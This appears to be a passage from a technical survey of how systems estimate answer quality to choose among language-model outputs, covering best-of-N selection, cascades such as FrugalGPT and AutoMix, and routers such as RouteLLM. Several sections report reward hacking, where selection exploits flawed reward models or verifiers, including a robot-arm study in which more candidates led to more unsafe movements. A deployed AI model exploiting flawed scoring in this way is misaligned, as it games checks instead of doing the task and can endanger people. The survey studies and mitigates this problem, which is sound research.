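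In one test, they sampled 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ achieved 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They then ran an experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, using small reward models trained on partly wrong labels. Soft selection reached the peak of the best-of-N curve without falling afterward. Where a reward model's scores disagreed with the gold model's throughout, the best $\lambda$ was 0, which means ignoring the reward.

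Both the cap and HedgeTune require some answers of known quality, which a reference-free estimator is meant to avoid. These answers are needed only once, before the system goes into use, so checking a few hundred might be practical. HedgeTune can also use a stronger judge model in place of known quality, but then the judge's errors affect the setting.

### Combining reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. As with the verifiers in Weaver, this helps less when the models share a weakness. Shared weaknesses are likely, because reward models are often trained on similar data. Gui and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found ensembles reduce this kind of failure but don't eliminate it.

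*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes combining models using weights fitted to true quality on a sample of queries. For maths problems, the fitting requires only the correct answers to the sampled problems. The best weights are not always finite, because the fit sometimes keeps improving as the selection gets sharper.

### Pessimism and caution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on answers the original model writes, and let $C$ measure how rare the desired answers are among them. If the desired answers make up 1% of the model's output, $C$ is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, every selection method falls short of the desired answers' quality by at least

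$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With a typical error of 0.05 and $C=100$, the bound is 0.125. More compute does not lower it, but a reward model with smaller errors would, and so would an answering model that writes good answers more often.

Best-of-N can come close to the bound only under strict conditions and with a well-chosen $N$, and it gets worse once $N$ is too large. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which also samples many answers but limits how far the final choice can depart from what the original model would usually write. They prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee and that the quality of its answers does not decline as $N$ grows. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, best-of-N with the OASST reward model improved and then got worse, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off.

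In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call the method overly conservative because it also rejects unusual answers that are better. They note that it rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. Block worked on both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

Their alternative, caution, lowers the reward of each unusual answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. On an unusual answer, the small network makes larger mistakes. If $\alpha(x,y)$ is its squared error, the system picks the answer with the highest

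$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Training the network requires queries and sampled answers but no labels. A network that reproduced the activations more accurately was less useful, because it also reproduced those of unusual answers well and so failed to flag them.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B and used the OASST reward model to choose among them. Each table entry gives the best accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

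| Benchmark | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. According to the paper's text, accuracy kept improving with $N$, but the table shows a small drop from 82.6% to 81.1%.

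On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward. The network was trained only on GSM8K answers, so its penalty favoured answers that resembled ordinary solutions to school arithmetic, yet it still selected better answers than the reward model did. Much of the benefit of caution on these benchmarks therefore came from ignoring the reward.

The format of the answers may explain part of this. BIG-Bench Hard includes many questions with only a few possible answers, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below what guessing would achieve. The reward model was probably choosing answers that did not end in the required form. In one of the paper's examples from GSM8K, it ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved that solution to 996th. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same improvement.

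### Choosing a robot's movements

The same problem can occur outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) studies a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and spoken-style instructions. The model proposes $N$ short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each one, scores it for safety and progress, and picks the best. The arm carries out five steps, then the process repeats.

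Khattar and colleagues deliberately gave the verifier faulty predictions. In one version, the positions of objects were wrong, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator, on 60 cases with ten attempts each.

On average, selection with the faulty verifiers still helped a little. As $N$ went from 1 to 75, the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate verifier, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%.

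On some tasks, results were much worse with a larger $N$. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with $N=5$ to 10% with $N=75$. When it was to place a banana, violations rose from 40% with $N=5$ to 80% with $N=50$. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples because they show the effect strongly, and each percentage comes from only ten attempts.

A separate count shows how more candidates can make a robot less safe. The researchers changed the selection rule to consider only movements the verifier predicted to be safe. With errors in the object positions, the number of decisions in which it picked a movement that broke a rule rose from 95 with $N=5$ to 161 with $N=75$. No selection rule that relies on the same verifier's predictions can filter out these mistakes, because the verifier predicted that the movements were safe.

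Soft selection raised safe completion at $N=75$ from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm was simulated as too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was simulated as too strong. Surprisingly, both results are slightly higher than the 49.8% for best-of-75 with the accurate verifier. The difference could be chance, or it may arise because the score covers only the next five steps, so even an accurate simulation is an imperfect guide to finishing the task. When the errors were in the object positions, soft selection raised safe completion by only about 1 percentage point, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

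Khattar and colleagues also tried the approach of *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fitting the relative weights of safety and progress to accurate scores. The fitted weights raised best-of-75's safe completion from 70% to 86% in the hardest tasks with simulated human hands nearby when the arm was simulated as too strong. Across all the held-out cases with that error, the gain was under 2 percentage points. When the arm was simulated as too weak, the fitted weights worsened both safe completion and violations.

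## Deciding after a cheap model has answered: FrugalGPT and its successors

Best-of-N selection uses extra compute on every query. A cascade instead uses a quality estimator to reduce compute, sending the query to a stronger model only when the cheap model's answer scores below a threshold. The cascade usually returns the stronger model's answer without scoring it.

### One hundred queries

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per query and gets 70 of 100 queries right. The strong model costs 20 per query and gets 90 right, including all 70 that the cheap model gets right. The estimator accepts 63 of the cheap model's right answers and 6 of its wrong ones.

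| Cheap model's answer | Accepted | Passed on | Right in the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right (70) | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong (30) | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| Total (100) | 69 | 31 | 86 |

The strong model can solve two-thirds of the queries that the cheap model gets wrong, so it should solve about 16 of the 24 of these that are passed on. The cascade costs 720 in total (100 for the cheap model and 620 for the strong one), compared with 2,000 for using the strong model every time. Passing on 31 queries at random would cost the same but give only about 76 correct answers.

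The cascade gets four fewer queries right than the strong model would alone, because the estimator accepted six wrong answers and the strong model would have got four of those queries right. Rejecting the seven right answers wasted 140 but did not reduce accuracy.

The cascade saves 1,280 and makes four more errors, so it is the better choice only if an error costs less than 320, the price of 16 calls to the strong model.

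### FrugalGPT

In March 2023, 10 million tokens of input cost $30 with GPT-4 and $0.20 with GPT-J, a small open model. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a cascade to exploit such price differences. Their estimator was DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any of the models answering the queries. They trained it on labelled examples to predict, from a query and an answer, whether the answer was right.

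The system also had to learn which models to ask, in what order, and where to set the thresholds. If $L$ is the list of models, $\tau$ the thresholds and $b$ the average budget per query, the problem is

$$\max_{L,\tau}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{quality}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le b$$

Chen and colleagues used queries with known answers to search for the best list of three models from 12 commercial ones. To save time, they skipped lists of models that rarely disagreed, because a second model that repeats the first one's answer adds only cost.

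One task was to read a financial headline and say whether it reported the price of gold going up, going down, staying the same, or none of these. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the search chose to call GPT-J first, then AI21's J1-Large, then GPT-4. The system accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37. The search picked both thresholds, including the low second one, for their effect on total accuracy and cost, so neither shows how likely an accepted answer is to be right.

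This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest model if the cheap models get some queries right that the strong one gets wrong, as GPT-J did on about 6% of the headlines. This cannot happen in the 100-query example, because the strong model solves every query that the cheap one does.

Chen and colleagues also measured how little they could spend and still match the best single model:

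| Task | Best single model | Its cost | Cascade's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gold headlines | GPT-4 | $33.1 | $0.6 | 98.3% |
| Does this sentence overrule an earlier case? | GPT-4 | $9.7 | $2.6 | 73.3% |
| Questions about a passage | GPT-3 | $72.5 | $29.6 | 59.2% |

The 98% saving became the paper's best-known figure, but it comes from a task with four possible answers and a dataset of 10,000 examples. A small model trained on that many labelled examples might have classified the headlines well by itself. The saving was smallest on the passage questions, whose answers are more varied. Chen and colleagues warn that the training examples must resemble the queries the system will later get. A service that answers tenants' questions one day and tax questions the next would have trouble meeting that condition.

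### AutoMix

*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) has the cheap model check its own answer instead of using a trained scorer. The questions are about a given text, so the model can check its answer against that text. In one example, according to the passage, the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank the first cup of tea in about 2737 BC, but Llama 2 13B answered 1990. Asked whether this was correct, the same model replied that the passage did not mention 1990 and rejected the answer. The system asks for such a verdict several times, with some randomness, and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as the confidence score $v$.

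These verdicts are noisy, so AutoMix adds a second step. It treats the quality that each model would achieve on the query as hidden and $v$ as an unreliable clue to it, a setup known as a partially observable Markov decision process. From as few as 50 labelled examples, it estimates how often each value of $v$ occurs when both models do well, when only the strong one does, and when neither does. It then takes the action with the highest expected quality minus $\lambda$ times the cost. With two models, this means passing the query on if

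$$\mathbb{E}[q_2 - q_1 \mid v] > \lambda c_2$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two models' qualities and $c_2$ is the strong model's cost.

Suppose $\lambda c_2$ is 0.1, and that on past queries the strong model did better by 0.4 on average when $v$ was near 0.5, but by only 0.05 when $v$ was near 0, because both models did badly on those queries. AutoMix would then send queries with $v$ near 0.5 to the strong model and return the cheap model's answer when $v$ is near 0, which a threshold on $v$ cannot do. Something similar happened with questions about research papers, where AutoMix learned that very low confidence from Mistral 7B often meant that GPT-4 would fail too.

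Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much quality each method gained per unit of extra spending, compared with always using the strong model. In the 100-query example, the cascade gains 16 right answers for an extra 620, while the strong model gains 20 for an extra 1,900, so the cascade gains 145% more right answers per unit spent. Averaged over the paper's 15 combinations of cheap model and dataset, this advantage was 59% for AutoMix with the second step, 57% for AutoMix with a plain threshold, and 14% for FrugalGPT. Nearly all of AutoMix's advantage therefore came from the self-check. But the second step made AutoMix the only method with a positive result in all 15 cases, while FrugalGPT did worse than random mixing in four.

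The prices in these tests favored self-checking, because GPT-4 cost 60 to 200 times as much as the cheap model and the repeated check counted as one more cheap call. The method also needs a text to check against, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not design it for general factual questions. Later work has tried other signals. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a method called SATER trains the answering models themselves to decline queries when their confidence is low.

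### When a threshold is the wrong rule

AutoMix's inequality compares two models, while most cascades use only the score of the cheap model's answer. Suppose the cheap model's answers to a tax question and a request for a tenant's letter both score 0.4. The strong model would probably score 0.9 on the letter but only 0.45 on the tax question. If a call to the strong model is worth its price only when it raises the score by at least 0.1, the system should send it only the letter, but a threshold on the cheap model's score would send both or neither.

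Dekoninck and colleagues worked out the best rule for any number of models and called it cascade routing. At each step, the system scores every set of models that includes those already run, by estimating the quality of the best answer the set would produce and subtracting $\lambda$ times the set's total cost. If the highest-scoring set contains only the models already run, the system stops. Otherwise it runs the cheapest remaining model in that set. The system can therefore start with the strong model, skip a model, or turn to a cheaper model after an expensive one has failed. They proved that a fixed threshold is optimal only when the estimates contain no information about how the later models' quality and cost vary from query to query.

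An experiment with stored answers from 11 models tested how much the results depend on the estimator. It simulated estimators by adding random noise to the true quality and cost. The table gives average quality over a range of budgets.

| Method | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixing models without looking at the query | 70.51 | 70.51 | 70.51 |
| Routing | 83.30 | 74.50 | 72.52 |
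| Cascade with thresholds | 84.25 | 73.75 | 69.74 |
| Cascade routing | 87.30 | 77.54 | 74.24 |

Cascade routing beats blind mixing, which chooses a model without looking at the query, by almost 17 points when the estimator is good but by less than 4 when it is bad. When the estimates are very noisy, the threshold cascade does worse than blind mixing.

Even a perfect check doesn't make the threshold work well. In the SWE-Bench experiment, the threshold cascade scored 38.5, 2 points below blind mixing, while cascade routing scored 54.2. A test suite returns only pass or fail, so a threshold either accepts every answer or requires a pass. If it requires a pass, a problem that no model can solve is run through all ten models.

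### Errors that both models make

A formula in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) shows what these hopeless queries do to a cascade. Let $D$ be 1 if the system passes a query on and 0 if not, let $p$ be the share it passes on, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be 1 when the cheap and the strong model are wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the models' error rates, the cascade's error rate is

$$(1-p)\,e_1 + p\,e_2 + \text{Cov}(D,E_2) - \text{Cov}(D,E_1)$$

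The first two terms together give the error rate of passing queries to the strong model at random, which is 23.8% in the 100-query example. The estimator lowers this rate by 14.7 points by catching the cheap model's errors. But it also sends the strong model more queries that the strong model will get wrong than random selection would, which adds 4.9 points and brings the error rate to 14%.

Even with no change in how well the estimator judges the cheap model, the cascade's accuracy depends on which wrong answers the estimator accepts. The cascade gets 90 right if the strong model could not have corrected any of the six wrong answers accepted, and 84 if it could have corrected all six. An estimator that mainly measures how hard a query is will tend towards 84, because it gives its lowest scores to queries that nobody can answer.

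*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested this with simulated scores on five benchmarks. All the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 on the cheap model's answers, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real confidence scores in the study. When the scores reflected only the cheap model's own errors, sending low-scoring queries to the stronger model beat sending the same number at random by 3.2 to 5.7 points. When the scores reflected shared difficulty as much as possible, the advantage was at most 2 points, and on three of the five benchmarks random selection did better. Validating a cascade's estimator only on the cheap model's answers can therefore be very misleading.

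With real scores, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the gain in the others was never more than 0.43 points. FrugalGPT's experiments all used cascades of three models, and Chen and colleagues did not compare these with the best two-model cascade.

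A system can also save money by letting the cheap model decline a query, without passing it on, when the expensive model would probably have to decline it too. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) tested this in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*. Across six benchmarks, it lowered a combined measure of errors, cost and refusals by an average of 2.2%.

### Reasoning models and the cost of a first try

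Reasoning models make the price of a call hard to predict because the amount of reasoning they write before answering depends on the query. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost of the text they generate.

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put Llama 3.1 405B, which answers without long reasoning, in front of several reasoning models and tested this setup on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. Llama checked its own answers, and the system returned an answer, passed the question to a reasoning model, or sent it to a human expert. In one setting, half the questions did not reach the reasoning model.

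Llama took an average of 12.4 seconds and the reasoning model Qwen3 235B took 125.9. If the half of the questions that Llama passed on were typical, the average time would be $12.4 + 0.5 \times 125.9$, or about 75 seconds, 40% less than with Qwen3 alone. The measured saving was 28%. With OpenAI's o3, the same calculation gives a saving of 32%, but the measured saving was 13%. The savings were smaller than calculated because the questions that Llama is unsure about also take a reasoning model longest, an effect Zellinger and Thomson call latency drag.

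The same effect also raises the cost. If the 31 queries passed on in the worked example cost 30 each instead of the usual 20, the cascade's total cost rises from 720 to 1,030. With Qwen3 as the expert, the real cascade saved only 2.1% of the money, because a call to Llama cost more than a third as much as a call to Qwen3. Accuracy fell from 99% to 96%, averaged over settings that sent up to 20% of questions to the expert. With DeepSeek R1, which cost about eight times as much per question as Qwen3, the same arrangement saved 36%, and accuracy fell from 96% to 93%.

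*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* assigns dollar costs to errors and to waiting. When waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat a cascade on hard maths questions if an error cost more than $0.10. The 100-query example gives a similar figure, since 16 calls to Qwen3 cost about $0.15. When a minute of waiting cost $0.50, the break-even cost of an error rose to $10.

The one exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even at $10,000 per error. Llama 3.1 405B gets fewer of these questions right than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it is much better at checking its own answers. At $10,000 per error, the cascade can win only if it makes no more errors than Qwen3 on the 250 test questions, so a single question could have reversed the result. Still, it seems that a first model that recognises its mistakes can be more useful in a cascade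 than one that makes fewer.

### Coding agents

An agent's failed first attempt can take an hour. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) used recordings of two models working alone to simulate a cascade on 466 real software problems. The cascade tried the small model GLM-4.7-Flash first and switched to the much larger GLM-4.7 if the small model failed or ran out of time. It used 16.4% less GPU time than the large model alone, but the average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6 because the large model had to start from scratch.

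Most of the saving came from problems that an engineer could fix within 15 minutes, where GPU time fell by a third. It fell by about 8.5% on the rest. The small model solved 62% of the easy problems but only 2% of those that would take an engineer more than an hour, so a workload of hard problems would probably use more GPU time with the cascade than without it.

Even this modest saving relied on a perfect estimator. The system accepted a fix only if it passed the benchmark's own tests, which a developer facing a new bug does not have. The best time limit for switching models was two hours, the maximum for any run in the study, so most decisions to switch must have depended on the tests rather than on running time, which Zhou and colleagues present as the deciding signal. The cascade solved slightly more problems than the large model, 73.4% compared with 71.2%, because it got two attempts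 at many problems and kept whichever passed the tests. With weaker tests, the system would accept wrong fixes from the small model, as Stroebl and colleagues found for programs written by weak models.

Switching sooner would waste less time. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes SWE-Router, in which a cheap model works for a few turns before a router decides, based on the model's progress, whether to hand the task over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) lets a model hand over in the middle of an answer. Its main result is that the cost depends on how well calibrated the model's estimate of its own success is, so calibration matters even more when switching happens earlier.

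### Inferring quality from agreement

A system that can afford several models' answers may not need a separate scorer. Smoothie, the method of Guha and colleagues, works out each model's quality from the distances between the answers' embeddings. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the average squared distance between model $i$'s answers and the unknown true answers, and let $\delta_{ij}$ be the average squared distance between the answers of models $i$ and $j$. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, then $\delta_{ij} = \epsilon_i + \epsilon_j$. Three models give three such equations, and solving them gives

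$$\epsilon_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}\right)$$

Suppose the distances are 5 between models A and B, 10 between A and C, and 13 between B and C. Model A's error is then $\frac{1}{2}(5 + 10 - 13) = 1$, and the same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C. Smoothie therefore ranks A best, without using any reference answers. With more models, it averages over all the pairs. Because models can be good at different things, it computes the distances from queries similar to the current one. In the tests, using only the most similar query worked best.

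Guha and colleagues report that Smoothie gains up to 10 points over methods that use no labels and up to 5 over methods that use them. Both figures come from a group of four models with about 3 billion parameters each. With these models, Smoothie reached 58.7%, compared with 48.7% for a random choice and 53.9% for a reward model trained on preferences. With five models of about 7 billion parameters, it beat the best single model by only 1.8 points. Smoothie also does not account for cost, and its standard version needs an answer from every model.

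The formula fails badly when models make the same errors. Suppose A's true error is 1, while B and C give the same wrong answer, each with an error of 9. The distance between B and C is 0, and A is at a distance of 10 from both. Smoothie then estimates an error of 0 for B and C and 10 for A, so it ranks the best model last.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they are related or accurate. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single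 model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

This also limits cascades that use agreement as their estimator. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes one, Agreement-Based Cascading, which passes a query to a stronger model when a group of models disagrees. If the whole group makes the same mistake, the query never reaches the stronger model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement across models works well when their errors differ, but that their shared blind spots limit how low the error rate can go.

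On three medical benchmarks, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 13% to 22% of answers were wrong even when all eight candidates agreed. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it retrieved evidence against the answer worked better, overturning 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

Meta Ranking uses a few labelled answers to other queries. A judge model compares the new query and answer with each labelled pair and picks the answer that seems more reliable. If the new answer compares well with answers known to be right, the system can accept it. *Enabling Weak LLMs to Judge Response Reliability via Meta Ranking* (2024) reports that Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, detected errors in Llama 2's answers better with this method than the much stronger GPT-3.5 Turbo did with P(True). A judge that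 small would add little to the cost of a cascade. The results were much worse in Japanese, however, so the method still depends on the judge's language ability.

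## Predicting quality before any answer exists: RouteLLM and later routers

A cascade calls the cheap model first, which adds cost and delay even when the strong model gives the final answer. A router selects a model from the query alone and calls only that model. In the 100-query example, a router that sent the same 31 queries to the strong model would cost 689 instead of 720, but it would have to identify those queries without the cheap model's answers.

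Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, gives the usual rule. For each model $m$, the router predicts the quality $\hat{s}(x,m)$ and the cost $\hat{c}(x,m)$ of an answer to query $x$, and picks the model with the highest

$$\hat{s}(x,m) - \lambda\,\hat{c}(x,m)$$

Suppose the router predicts that the cheap model's version of the tenant's letter would have a quality of 0.80 and cost 1, while the strong model's would have a quality of 0.88 and cost 20.

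| $\lambda$ | Cheap model | Strong model | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.005 | 0.795 | 0.780 | cheap |
| 0.002 | 0.798 | 0.840 | strong |

The strong model adds 0.08 in quality for 19 more in cost, so the choice changes at $\lambda = 0.08/19$, or about 0.0042. An error that affects both quality predictions equally cancels out. But if the router overrates only the cheap model, by 0.03, the choice changes at about 0.0026, and a developer who set $\lambda$ to 0.003 would get the cheap model when the strong one was the right choice.

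*IPR* (Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that Amazon offers to its cloud customers, which uses a different rule. The customer sets a tolerance $\tau$, and the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is at least $1-\tau$ times the highest prediction. For the letter, a tolerance of 10% sets the threshold at 0.792, so the router picks the cheap model, while a tolerance of 5% raises it to 0.836, which only the strong model meets.

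### RouteLLM

In 2024, output from Claude 3 Opus cost 60 times as much as output from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between a strong and a weak model, such as GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral 8x7B. They trained the routers mainly on 80,000 user votes from Chatbot Arena.

On average, each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak, and pooled the votes that compared a strong model with a weak one. They discarded the answers and kept only the query and the winner. They also added about 1,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and spent about $700 collecting about 120,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 picked the winner.

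The router estimates the probability that the strong model would beat the weak one on a query, and sends the query to the strong model if that probability is at least $\alpha$. Ong and colleagues tried four ways to make the estimate. The first fits the Bradley–Terry formula anew for each query, giving a vote on a closely matching query ten times the weight of a vote on an unrelated one. The second, matrix factorisation, represents each model and each query as a list of numbers and learns to compute a score from the two lists. The other two are text classifiers, one built on the small language model BERT and the other on Llama 3 8B.

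A win probability does not measure how much better the strong model's answer would be. The strong model might win 70% of votes on the tenant's letter because its wording is slightly nicer, and 60% of votes on a tax question because the weak model often gets the amount wrong. A router with $\alpha = 0.65$ would then use the strong model for the letter but not for the tax question, where it matters more.

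To measure the result, Ong and colleagues computed how much of the quality gap between the two models the router recovers:

$$\frac{r_{\text{router}} - r_{\text{weak}}}{r_{\text{strong}} - r_{\text{weak}}}$$

In the 100-query example, 86 right answers would recover 80% of the gap between 70 and 90. Calling the strong model every time recovers 100% but saves nothing, so RouteLLM averages the fraction of the gap recovered over different shares of calls to the strong model. Random routing averages 0.5. In one of the paper's plots, a router recovered half the gap by sending about 37% of queries to GPT-4, compared with 50% for random routing.

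Ong and colleagues report that their routers cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks with little loss of quality. The routers also worked for pairs of models not in the training data. That makes sense if they mostly learned to predict how hard a query is, which is useful for choosing between any strong model and weak model. Such predictions would be much less useful for choosing between two equally good models with different strengths.

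### Looking up similar queries

A nearest-neighbour router needs no training. It keeps a record of past queries and how well each model answered them. When a new query arrives, the router finds the $k$ past queries with the most similar embeddings and averages each model's results on them. If the cheap model did well on 20 of the 25 queries most similar to the tenant's, and the strong model on 22, the predictions are 0.80 and 0.88. A difference of two queries could easily be chance.

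Li compared nearest neighbours with linear models, matrix factorisation, neural networks and more elaborate designs, on data from three public leaderboards and a set of questions about images. Nearest neighbours matched the learned routers and often beat them. Li's explanation is that similar queries tend to suit the same models, so averaging over nearby queries is enough and needs fewer examples than a learned router. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found much the same on five benchmarks. It measured how often a router ranks a model that gets the query right above one that gets it wrong. None of 11 other routers improved on nearest neighbours by more than 0.006, and they had no clear advantage on hard queries either.

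However, queries that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. A request for a website, for example, may be for a simple personal page or for a site with many functions. *VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe the abilities a query requires, such as reasoning or coding, and then looks up past queries with similar descriptions. The method was tested on a sample from *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), which records over 405,000 results from earlier models. It scored 48.6 on a measure that combines accuracy and cost, compared with 34.4 for ordinary nearest neighbours.

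The size of this advantage depends on the benchmark and on how the data are split. When Tang and colleagues used 50% of the data for training instead of 80%, ordinary nearest neighbours rose to 44.4 and their own method rose to 53.7. On a second benchmark, the same change reduced the advantage from 4.4 points to 0.9.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes the whole query before it writes its first word. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activations that an open model produces during this step. A small neural network converts the activations at the end of the query into the probability that each candidate model will answer correctly. The open model doesn't have to write anything, so it added less than 1% to cost and running time in the main test.

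A model outside the candidate pool can read the query, so the method also works for commercial models whose activations are secret. The activations of Qwen3.5-122B often predicted another open model's success better than that model's own activations did. Hsu and colleagues' results with confidence scores also suggested that a model has no special advantage in predicting its own reliability.

For a group of 11 strong models, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for nearest neighbours and 0.80 for the best router that used only the text. But this AUROC compares one model's answers to different queries. A router could get a high AUROC by detecting hard queries without distinguishing between models, so the accuracy of the routed answers is a better test.

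Varshney and colleagues also tested the router on unfamiliar subjects. Training it only on science and technology questions lowered its accuracy on humanities and social science by 0.74 points. They call this the smallest loss of any router, but their table shows a loss of 0.43 points for nearest neighbours. When they left Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, out of the training data, accuracy on that test fell by 11.4 points. Altered queries can also mislead routers, and *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) examines this weakness.

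### Predicting quality for each length

The rule at the start treats the strong model's cost as fixed, although a shorter answer would cost less. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) predicts the quality of each model's answer at 16 length settings, from 10 tokens to no stated limit. The router picks the best combination of model and length, then adds an instruction such as "use at most 200 tokens" to the query.

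Suppose the strong model could write the tenant's letter at a quarter of the usual length, for a cost of 5, with a predicted quality of 0.86. At $\lambda = 0.005$ this option scores 0.835, compared with 0.795 for the cheap model and 0.780 for the strong model at full length. A router that considered only full-length answers would choose the cheap model.

To train the router, Xue and colleagues took about 31,000 queries and collected answers at every length from 15 open models. They scored the answers with a judge model, which they chose from four candidates because its scores correlated best with human ratings (0.82 on a sample of 500 answers). The router reached an average quality of 0.8 at a fifth to a quarter of the cost other routers needed.

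Asking for shorter answers does not by itself explain the result. When Xue and colleagues added a request to be concise to the other routers' queries, those routers still needed 68% to 70% of the best model's cost to match its quality, compared with 25% for R2-Router. The other routers still estimated high costs for large models, so they rarely chose them.

### Training without an answer key

All these routers need past queries with graded answers, which a new service may not have. In *Routing with Generated Data*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model use short descriptions of the subjects to write 5,000 practice queries and answers for each of four benchmarks.

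A developer can treat the generated answers as an answer key or ignore them. Niu and colleagues' own method, CASCAL, ignores them and compares the candidate models' answers with each other. An answer scores higher if more models give it, and confident models count for more. CASCAL then groups similar queries and ranks the models within each group. It sends a new query to the three best models for the closest group and chooses the answer by vote.

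The table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks for six models with over 20 billion parameters. LLMRank and Avengers are routers that use an answer key. The weak generator was Exaone 3.5, with 7.8 billion parameters.

| Router | Real queries | Queries from the weak generator |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLMRank | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Avengers | 63.4 | 58.9 |
| CASCAL | 63.6 | 61.1 |

LLMRank was the most accurate when real answers were available, but CASCAL was the most accurate with the weak generator, because a small model can write useful questions that it cannot answer. On the questions it wrote, the generator's answers agreed with those of the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash only 66% of the time for one benchmark and 75% for another.

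Like Smoothie, CASCAL fails when most candidates make the same mistake. It also needs three calls per query, and its vote would not work for the tenant's letter.

### How much routers gain

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on over 400,000 recorded results from 33 models and 21 datasets. Most of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All the methods fell far short of a perfect router, mainly because they failed to pick a model that could answer the query when the pool contained one.

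Varshney and colleagues used this benchmark's data for a group of 11 strong models and a group of 20 small ones. They also collected new answers from nine models of different sizes, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table gives accuracy when the routers ignore cost.

| Method | Strong models | Small models | Mixed sizes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 65.4 | 71.2 | 82.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.0 | 73.4 | 80.2 |
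| Matrix factorisation, as in RouteLLM | 72.3 | 73.4 | 82.1 |
| Neural network on the query's text | 73.5 | 73.9 | 83.0 |
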